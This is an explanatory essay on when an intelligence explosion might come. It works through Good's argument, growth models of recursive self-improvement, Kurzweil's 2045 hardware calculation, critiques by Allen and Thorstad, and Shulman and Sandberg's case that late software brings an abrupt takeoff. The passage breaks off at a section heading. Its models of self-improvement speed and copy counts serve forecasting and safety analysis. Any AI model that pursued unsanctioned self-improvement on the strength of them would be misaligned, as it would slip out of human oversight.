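# When an intelligence explosion might come: the 2045 estimate, the gap between software and hardware, and why forecasts disagree

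## What a forecast of an intelligence explosion predicts

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement makes the next come faster. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the best-known argument for it around 1960. Forecasters have since predicted dates that are decades apart. They also disagree about how long the change would take, with estimates ranging from days to most of a lifetime.

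AI already does a little of the work of building AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, notes that researchers have used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (the basic arithmetic of a neural network) and to help write the code for new systems. When AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, it is called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for everything from a laboratory where people still do almost all of the work to one where they do none, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. A company can therefore truthfully say that recursive self-improvement has begun even if no explosion follows.

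"Singularity" has several meanings. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the end state that an intelligence explosion leads to, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. In mathematics, it is a point where a curve rises to infinity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it for the time around 2045 when, by his forecast, machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence by so much that life is transformed.

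### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. His earlier version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), required only that the machine be "good enough" to design a better one.

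Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. People will build a machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. The better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats.
4. The gains stay large enough, and come quickly enough, to add up to an explosion.

Good stated the premises about building the machine and about design. The premise about repetition is only implicit in his text, and Ord makes it explicit. Only the fourth premise concerns speed, and Good supported it with the word "unquestionably" and no argument about rates. He came closest to giving a number when he replied to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if such a machine were possible, one that cost twice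 as much could probably be ultraintelligent. His guess covers the price of the first step beyond human ability, but not how long the later steps would take.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that the repetition depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, the assumption that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He thought doubting this assumption was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. Twenty-seven authors then commented on his paper in a journal's special issue, and he noted with mild disappointment that none had focused on the assumption.

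Repeated self-improvement does not by itself guarantee an intelligence explosion, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) shows with a simple sum. If a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and each generation gains half as much as the one before (1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8), it can keep improving forever without ever getting past 2.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, instead proposed a model in 1985 in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. In this model, which Ord retells, the researchers are AIs that run on the computers they speed up. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years.

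The effect of any proposed feedback loop depends on how the size of each gain and the length of each cycle change from one cycle to the next. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shrink towards zero fast enough, however large the gain in each one. He thinks it highly unlikely that real cycles could do that, since many of them may take months or years. With cycles of fixed length, capability can still grow faster than any exponential curve, but it can't become infinite on a particular date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally believes it will.

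### Three questions inside one date

A date for "the intelligence explosion" usually packs together answers to three separate questions:

- When will AI be able to do AI research?
- Will the feedback then sustain itself?
- How abrupt will the result be?

The forecast date for AI that can do AI research depends heavily on the milestone chosen. Good's machine had to beat every person at every intellectual task, which is far more than an explosion needs, because AI research is only a small part of human intellectual work. Recent forecasters choose narrower milestones, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder (AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers) and Superhuman AI Researcher (AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it had to rely on one alone).

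Whether the feedback sustains itself is a question about returns. A common way to model it, which Ord sets out and then criticises, uses one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, k is a constant, and the exponent p describes how strongly current capability feeds into further progress. If p is 0, there is no feedback and capability rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is 1, capability grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

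Forecasters use "takeoff speed" to describe how abrupt an intelligence explosion would be. It is the time it takes to go from a stated milestone, such as automated AI research, to far more capable AI, and it is meaningful only if both the start and end points are specified. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "fast" takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and a "moderate" one as lasting months or years. Thorstad also describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months. Ordinary exponential growth with a doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce the same thousandfold rise.

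Asking forecasters only when AI will automate AI research can hide a large disagreement about how fast AI will improve afterwards. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both expect AI to take over all AI research at the start of 2035. They agree on how to measure its capability and that it will be growing at a rate of 50% a year on that day. Ana thinks that p is 1.5, which means AI becomes a hundred times as capable after 3.6 years, in 2038. Ben thinks that p is 0.5, in which case it takes 36 years, until 2071.

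They could also agree on p and still disagree. Ana's equation reaches infinity after four years, so something has to stop the process before then, and nobody knows how far it will get. If the limit is ten times the 2035 level, her explosion ends in less than three years and produces a much smaller change. Someone could also accept Good's argument and expect nothing sudden. Prinz (2012) points out that Chalmers himself allowed decades for each step after the first human-level AI.

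### What goes into AI progress

The exponent p summarizes how AI improves, which depends on four inputs. Hardware is the stock of chips, which sets how many operations a developer can run. Software is the algorithms and training methods, which determine how much capability each operation yields. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, code or problems with answers that a program can check. Researchers decide what to try and run the experiments, which also use hardware.

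Forecasters often combine hardware and software in a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical computation × software efficiency

If a company triples its physical computation and finds methods that need only a quarter as much computation for the same result, its effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12. Better data usually counts as an efficiency gain because it gets more capability out of the same chips. Researchers increase both factors but aren't counted as a separate factor.

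That changes once AI can do the research. In Ord's account of the recent models, the amount of AI labour is then computation multiplied by efficiency. If someone halves the computation needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run two, and both work on the next improvement. This feedback loop needs no new chips, so it is faster than one that runs through hardware, where someone has to design and manufacture the chips first.

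Ord puts this labour into an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Two things slow growth in the equation. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output; λ, which is at most 1, measures how much of the extra effort counts. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which β measures. With hardware fixed and AI doing all the research, p equals 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if it is smaller. A measures efficiency here, so strictly the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

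Thorstad's scepticism concerns β. He cites work on drug research, where approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He also cites the semiconductor industry, where Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity roughly every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies added enough labour and capital to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

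These figures are good evidence that ideas get harder to find. They can't show that β exceeds λ for AI software, because a more efficient AI researcher can help develop the next one, unlike a new drug. They do show that a large workforce can work hard and only keep progress steady, so anyone who predicts acceleration needs to estimate both β and λ.

Thorstad also objects that, even if the feedback is strong at first, it has to stay strong while capability grows by several orders of magnitude. A curve can fit decades of data without showing where the growth will stop. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and in a well-known model from 1960 it reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

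Effective compute measures the inputs to a model. To measure what the model can do, forecasters rely on two other measures. One is the time horizon, which the AI evaluation organisation METR uses. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the working time a skilled person would need rather than the time the model takes. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

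The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model. Models that do better on the harder benchmarks score higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. This choice of scale is a convention, so a score is informative only when compared with another score.

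Either measure can rise because a company bought more chips or because AI helped its researchers, and the measure alone doesn't show which. A steep curve is therefore much better evidence about when AI might be able to do AI research than about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### Vinge's window

The first well-known dated forecast came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that March, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's earlier view that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge's own period has about four years left.

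The window is for the arrival of an intelligence greater than ours, by any of four routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might, together with their users. People might merge so closely with their machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. These routes overlap with automated AI research, but the window is not a forecast of when that research will be automated.

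Vinge based his view of the speed on a separate argument, which he presented as the best analogy he had. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected minds that could do this even faster to bring a similarly large break with the past, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". The analogy can make a large change in speed believable, but it doesn't show whether a takeoff would last two days or twenty years.

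The dates relied on the trend in computer hardware, which gives a date only if one knows how much hardware is enough. In 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reported that a minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be as much as a factor of ten billion. The two estimates differ by about 23 doublings, or some 46 years at one doubling every two years, which is longer than Vinge's whole 25-year window.

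He granted that if the larger figure was right, the singularity might never come, because hardware progress could stall first. He expected the software to be the tricky part, with many false starts. He thought it would arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, but didn't say how long after.

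## How Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Unlike Vinge, Ray Kurzweil put a date on the software as well as the hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. The 2029 date depends on how quickly researchers can learn how the brain works. The 2045 date comes from a short calculation about the price of computation that doesn't include software.

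In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that an outside observer finds it hard to see past. He doesn't expect anything to become infinite in 2045. Dating that kind of event requires a threshold for how much change is enough, and he chose an amount of computation.

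### The calculation

Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of one human brain takes about 10^16 computations per second. Rounding the population up to ten billion, he multiplied the two to get 10^26 for the whole human race.

He then estimated how much computing capacity the world would add each year. He expected yearly spending on computation to rise from more than $10^11 in 2005 to $10^12 by 2030. $1,000 goes into $10^12 10^9 times, so that spending would add 10^9 times the capacity that $1,000 buys.

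| | Early 2030s, low | Early 2030s, high | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^20 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending | $10^12 | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| New capacity each year (computations per second) | 10^26 | 10^29 | 10^35 |
| New capacity as a multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The multiplications are correct, though the range for the early 2030s can look like a mistake. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, gives the range as 10^26 to 10^29 but includes only the lower figure for what $1,000 would buy, 10^17, which can't produce the upper end. The upper end depends on a parenthesis in the book, where Kurzweil says $1,000 would probably buy a thousand times more, about 10^20, if people used chips designed for a single task and borrowed idle computers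 over the internet.

Kurzweil's threshold is harder to defend. He held that matching all human brains in the early 2030s wouldn't expand intelligence profoundly enough, but that a billion times as much would. AI Impacts accepts that a billionfold increase might serve as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should have happened, but sees no reason why the disruption would take that long. If a thousandfold increase were enough, the high estimate would put the singularity in the early 2030s.

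AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of brains. This mismatch probably makes little difference, since computers last only a few years.

### Thirty doublings in fifteen years

For $1,000 to buy 10^26 computations per second instead of 10^17, price-performance (the computation a dollar buys) has to grow a billionfold, which takes about 30 doublings. The early 2030s and the mid-2040s are roughly 15 years apart, so each doubling can take only six months. At one doubling every two years, the same growth would take 60 years and finish around 2090.

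According to Kurzweil, the price-performance of computing doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and about once a year by 2005. His historical data contained no doubling time as short as six months. He also compared the mainframe he used as a student in 1967 with his 2004 notebook computer and, from processor speed and cost alone, calculated a doubling time of 18.5 months.

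The six-month figure arises partly because the start and end of the calculation don't lie on the same curve. In an appendix, Kurzweil fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data, where S is the number of computations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the early 2030s, Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^19, a hundred times the low figure in his calculation, so his starting figure was cautious. For 2045 it gives roughly 2 × 10^24, about one-fortieth of the 10^26 needed. The formula doesn't reach 10^26 until 2049, doubling about every nine months along the way, so his final figure was a few years early. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil gives 2050 as the year by which $1,000 of computing will exceed all human brains.

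On a curve this steep, an error of a factor of forty moves the date by only four years. So the date looks robust against almost any error in the other inputs, as long as the steepness is right. Kurzweil's higher estimate for the brain, which includes the detailed behaviour of every neuron, is 10^19 computations per second instead of 10^16. Closing that thousandfold gap would take seven and a half years with nine-month doublings, but twenty with two-year doublings.

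### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep getting shorter because, he argues, each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

Kurzweil's equations assume that computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These two assumptions produce ordinary exponential growth, which is the case p = 1 in the equation dA/dt = k × A^p. To make the doublings speed up, he also assumed that spending on computation grows exponentially, which produces double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He recognised that any p above 1 would produce infinite knowledge at a finite date, but he found that hard to imagine in a world with finite matter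 and energy.

The third assumption is hard to reconcile with the calculation of 2045. In these equations, the doubling time stays fixed unless spending rises. Kurzweil holds spending at $10^12 a year from 2030 to the mid-2040s, perhaps as a precaution, but still assumes that growth accelerates during that period. His equations also leave out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, which Thorstad documents in the semiconductor industry itself.

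The equations also leave out the moment Good described, when a machine takes over the design work. In them, computing power feeds back into knowledge the same way in 1950 as in 2040, whether people or machines do the research. If AI did take over chip design in the 2030s, the equations would not reflect the change.

Critics often complain that Kurzweil chose trends that suit his argument. Aircraft speed is a standard counterexample, since the jet speed record dates from 1976 and Concorde stopped flying in 2003. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argues that actual growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens.

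Kurzweil agrees that progress in any single technology levels off, but he argues that another technology then takes over, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each did after the electromechanical calculator. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them. In *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he told Dag Spicer of the Computer History Museum that Intel's chief technology officer expected the change in the 2010s. It didn't happen, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) still describes the transistor's successors as future technologies.

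The complaint about selected trends is a fair criticism of a general law of technology, but it is a weaker objection to the 2045 date, which requires only that the trend in computing continue.

### What $1,000 has bought since 2005

Computing has become much cheaper since 2005, though more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. By his reckoning, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the rate he gives in the book. His 2005 formula predicts growth of about 220,000-fold over those 18 years, some twenty times more. Under that formula, the doubling time should have fallen below a year, but by his figures it got longer.

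In the interview with Spicer, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 computations per second by 2019, even with conventional silicon. His 2024 chart of the best price-performance achieved up to 2023 has a scale that ends at 10^12 computations per second per dollar. At that level $1,000 buys 10^15, so four years after the deadline hardware was still short of his forecast by a factor of at least ten. His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. In 2005 he extrapolated that they would reach 10^16 computations per second early in the next decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

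Other measurements show slower growth. In a 2022 study for Epoch AI, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu compared 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil tracks the best machine available at each date, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a trend to many chips, so the two rates needn't agree.

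It is also hard to decide what counts as one computation. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, gives a rough idea of what $1,000 buys in 2026. It performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia also advertises 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second for AI work, but these use 4-bit numbers, and the count assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

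A 32-bit number can take more than four billion values, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen. Many AI models still work well with 4-bit numbers, so the card's higher figure for 4-bit operations has some practical meaning. But if a trend line switches from 32-bit to 4-bit operations, part of the apparent fall in price comes from the change in arithmetic. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^17 for 2026. The card falls short of that by a factor of about 60 when counting 4-bit operations and nearly 2,000 when counting 32-bit operations. It's unclear which comparison is right, because his estimate for the brain doesn't specify a precision.

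The slower rate matters more for the 2045 estimate than the shortfall so far. Suppose that $1,000 bought 10^15 computations per second in 2023, the most that Kurzweil's chart allows, and that price-performance keeps doubling every 16 months. Then $1,000 would buy about 10^20 in 2045, a millionth of what his calculation requires, and wouldn't buy the required 10^26 until about 2072. If doubling took two and a half years, $1,000 wouldn't buy that much until the twenty-second century.

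Higher spending can't close this gap, because the world would have to spend a million times Kurzweil's $10^12 a year, which is thousands of times the size of the world economy. At his original level of spending, new capacity in 2045 would be about a thousand times that of all human brains. That could still transform human life if the software were good enough, but he based the 2045 date on a much higher threshold.

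### Where the software was to come from

Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would require software as well as fast hardware. In 2005 he expected hardware equivalent to one brain to cost $1,000 by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer. This timeline matches the date of 2029 he had given in 1999 for a machine that could pass the Turing test. A machine passes if a judge communicating with it by text can't tell it from a person.

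He expected to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, in three steps:

1. Scanners would show the brain in ever finer detail. Kurzweil reported that their resolution was doubling every year, and he expected tiny robots to scan the brain from inside during the 2020s.
2. Researchers would turn the scans into working models of separate brain regions. In the interview with Spicer he counted about 20 regions that they had already modelled and simulated, including parts of the auditory and visual cortex.
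3. Engineers would extract the brain's methods from these models and run them on much faster hardware.

A machine that matched people at pattern recognition would also have a computer's usual advantages, such as speed, accurate memory and the ability to share what it has learned. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, predicted that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then "soar past it". His two dates are 16 years apart, which is a slow takeoff by the standards of Bostrom's scenarios.

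Kurzweil's argument is weakest in the step from data to understanding. As AI Impacts points out, he argues that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially, but he doesn't measure how much of it the software needs or how many years that will take. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with gaining biological insight. Data might double every year while insight grows only linearly. Genetics partly supports this view, because the cost of reading a genome has fallen far faster than biologists have learned what the genes do.

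### Paul Allen's objection

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known case against the 2045 date in a 2011 article in *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 unless scientific progress accelerated massively.

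He and Greaves thought that what they called the complexity brake might prevent that acceleration. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because each closer look reveals more variation among its neurons. Progress in understanding would then slow even as the scanners improved. Their argument applies the same worry about ideas getting harder to find to neuroscience.

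Kurzweil (2011) replied irritably in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. He said he had written the book to answer criticisms that included the claim that software is "stuck in the mud."

One of the book's answers is a comparison with the human genome project, which critics had expected to take thousands of years at 1990 speeds but which finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Another is that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain, because the genome that specifies it is quite small.

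Neither reply fully answers the objection. Sequencing the genome had a known end, and more speed was enough to reach it, but nobody knows how much scanning it would take to understand thought. The genome is short partly because the cell it works in, the chemistry of a growing body and years of experience supply what it leaves out. An engineer who started with only the genome would have to reproduce all of that.

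Neuroscience has since developed much as Allen expected. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. No robots scan brains from the inside. Having a wiring diagram is also still a long way from understanding how the brain works.

AI software still improved enormously, by the third route on Allen's list. Engineers built large neural networks that only loosely resemble the brain and trained them on huge amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil himself credits algorithmic innovations and big data for AI's recent breakthroughs, such as writing essays, passing bar exams and turning plain-language instructions into computer code.

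Allen was right that understanding the brain would take a long time, but this mattered much less than he thought. Kurzweil was right that software would keep improving, but his argument for 2029 relied on brain scans and the advances came from elsewhere, so his success is weak evidence for his method. Cheap computation did help, because training these networks takes a great deal of it. That supports his broader view that falling hardware prices make new kinds of software possible.

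### What Kurzweil keeps and what he changes

Kurzweil keeps both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity is Nearer* and writes that the world is still on schedule. The milestone for 2029 is still the Turing test, under the strict rules he agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He now adds that a machine would have to hide its strengths to pass, since instant answers to hard mathematical questions would give it away. By the time an AI can pass, he expects it to be far better than the best humans in most fields. His prediction for 2029, now three years away, therefore involves more than an AI matching an ordinary person in conversation.

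Kurzweil has changed how he describes 2045. In 2005, the threshold was the point at which the computers produced in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In the introduction and opening chapter of his 2024 book, the singularity is the point at which people merge with AI and extend their own minds "many millions-fold". He expects this to begin in the 2030s, when people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. He also expects self-improving AI and mature nanotechnology in that decade.

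The new threshold needs far less computation. A millionfold extension of one brain takes 10^22 computations per second. If price-performance keeps doubling every 16 months from the level his chart allows for 2023, that much computation would cost about $100,000 per person in 2045. Some people could afford that, whereas the original threshold would be out of reach by a factor of a million.

Kurzweil's 2045 date now depends on a connection between the brain and a computer, and chip prices are little help in predicting when one will be ready. It would have to be safe, carry thoughts in both directions, and work well enough for the outside hardware to become part of a person's mind. For the decade after 2024, Kurzweil forecasts only simple brain-computer interfaces, which he thinks will affect daily life about as much as smartphones do. That would leave roughly ten years to get from those to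 a millionfold expansion of the mind.

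## Shulman and Sandberg on software arriving after the hardware

Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to arrive about a decade after hardware as powerful as the brain became cheap. In 2010 Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of AI, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University concluded that the longer the software lags behind the hardware, the more sudden an intelligence explosion would be.

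They started from an argument that they found in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, put it roughly like this:

1. Computers more powerful than the human brain will become inexpensive within several decades.
2. Once they are inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI, and then superhuman AI, within another two decades.
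3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his and Shulman's conference talk, Sandberg (2010) used rough dates in an example where cheap hardware arrives by 2040, the software takes up to 30 more years, and an intelligence explosion follows by 2070. He didn't derive the 30 years from anything.

Sandberg found the premise about hardware quite plausible, though Moravec has pushed back his own forecast. In the 1990s, Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s, but by 2009 he thought it would take another 20 or 30 years because prices were falling more slowly (Grace 2015).

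### From cheap hardware to working software

Critics of the argument, including Chalmers, usually attack the premise about software, because people could have a fast computer and still not know how to program it to think.

Faster hardware helps researchers develop AI software. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) describes two of the ways. Many algorithms perform better on faster hardware, and researchers can run more experiments in the same time. Shulman and Sandberg found such benefits in chess, text processing and computer vision. They also noted that the spread of computers had drawn more clever people into computer science.

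But they thought the link was weak in many fields, where better software often produced bigger jumps than better hardware. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. This comparison is rough, since nobody knows what a billionfold improvement in intelligence would look like.

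Sandberg suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which more people and faster machines can't speed up much. Researchers have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before they can plan the next one. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten.

A 2026 essay by Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson, MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, makes a stronger case for hardware. Many of the basic ideas behind modern AI are old. Claude Shannon used statistics to predict the next piece of an English text in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, in 1957. What researchers lacked was affordable computation. Brown and Fogelson estimate what it would have cost, in today's dollars, to do the roughly 10^26 operations that go into training a model like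 Anthropic's Claude Opus:

| Year | Cost of the computation |
|---|---|
| 1946 | $9,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 2012 | $12 billion |
| 2026 | $105 million |

Researchers could not have built Claude Opus in 1946, however good their ideas. Brown and Fogelson also argue that cheaper hardware would have brought the missing algorithms sooner, because impressive results would have shown researchers which ideas to pursue. That is plausible but harder to establish, since it's easy to pick out the right ideas from the 1950s once you know which ones worked.

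Their figures show that cheap hardware was necessary. The argument Shulman and Sandberg examined also depends on cheap hardware being enough for the software to follow within about twenty years. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this, because the next breakthrough may require a different combination of hardware, software and algorithm. If so, making today's chips cheaper might do little to bring it closer.

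### Why late software would be more abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg's main result depends on how much spare hardware there is when the software arrives, not on the date it arrives.

If the software is ready as soon as any computer can run it, the first human-level AI will need one of the most powerful machines researchers can afford, leaving little computing power for a second copy. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper or people buy more of it, so the explosion starts at the pace of Moore's law.

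If the software comes much later than the hardware, the same program will run on cheap machines. Its developers can run many copies on the first day, or fewer copies at higher speed. They might also be able to build a larger and more intelligent version. They could use all of this extra capacity to improve AI straight away.

For example, suppose a laboratory's fixed budget buys just enough hardware to run one human-level AI in 2040, and price-performance doubles every two years. If the software arrives in 2040, the laboratory can run one copy then and 32 copies ten years later, after five doublings. If the software arrives in 2050, the laboratory can run 32 copies immediately. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured a slower doubling time of two and a half years for graphics processors, and at that rate the laboratory could run 16 copies in 2050.

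| Delay before the software arrives | Copies on the first day, doubling every 2 years | Copies on the first day, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 6 | 4 |
| 10 years | 32 | 16 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 256 |
| 30 years | 32,768 | 4,096 |

The difference between the two decades in the paper and the three in Sandberg's summary matters a great deal, because with a two-year doubling time the extra decade multiplies the number of copies by 32.

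Sceptics who think AI software is extremely difficult have good reason to expect a late singularity, but on this argument they should also expect a sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. One way is to argue that hardware progress will stall. If chips stopped getting cheaper in 2040, software that arrived in 2070 would have no more spare capacity to use than software that arrived in 2040.

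An early singularity would also be easier to see coming, because people can track the price of hardware. A late one could come after decades of disappointment and depend on a single insight. Sandberg worried that most societies would be unprepared, and that developers would have strong incentives to cut corners and little time to make the AI safe. He considered slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests the opposite approach, in which large, well-funded laboratories buy hardware early so that one of them reaches superhuman AI before small teams can afford it. But this might speed up AI and leave less time for safety research.

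### Training a model and running it

Sandberg assumed that just running the first human-level AI would take most of the computing power its developers could afford. But training one of today's AI models takes far more computation than running a single copy of it.

Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. Training on a token takes roughly six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Beyond this threefold difference, the rest of the gap comes from the amount of text. A large model may train on ten trillion tokens, and one copy writing ten tokens a second would need more than 30,000 years to produce that many.

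Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could have run on the chips that trained it. *Counting AGIs* sets out his calculation:

1. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 operations per second.
2. GPT-4 had around 5 × 10^11 parameters, so generating one token took about 10^12 operations.
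3. The chips could therefore generate about three million tokens per second.
4. At ten tokens per second for each copy, that is enough for 300,000 copies.

Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of the training computation to 2 × 10^25 operations, which would reduce the answer to 200,000. The real number was probably lower still, because chips that generate text often have to wait for data from memory and so perform fewer operations per second than they do in training.

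The size of the model makes little difference to this calculation. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much computation per token in both training and use, so the two effects cancel. Training on more text in the same number of days raises the number of copies. Davidson expected each new generation of GPT to train on ten times as much data as the last, and the number of copies to rise tenfold with it.

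Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a more recent estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, starting from the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models. They put these at the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and estimated that the chips could produce around 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5.

Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is the hard part. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for METR's software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make the same output equal to the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about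 300 million.

The 2010 argument would have counted brains instead. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, the same chips match only about 100,000 people. If it does 10^18, one of the brain-emulation estimates Grace lists, they match about 100. So the choice of method matters far more here than any uncertainty about the number of chips.

The estimate of 7 million workers covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so it doesn't describe a workforce of human-level AIs. GPT-5 couldn't replace a human researcher, but the estimate gives an idea of how much labour might become available if a later model could. The leading AI laboratories employ roughly 10,000 people between them, and even the bottom of the estimate's interval is 40 times that number.

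### A different kind of overhang

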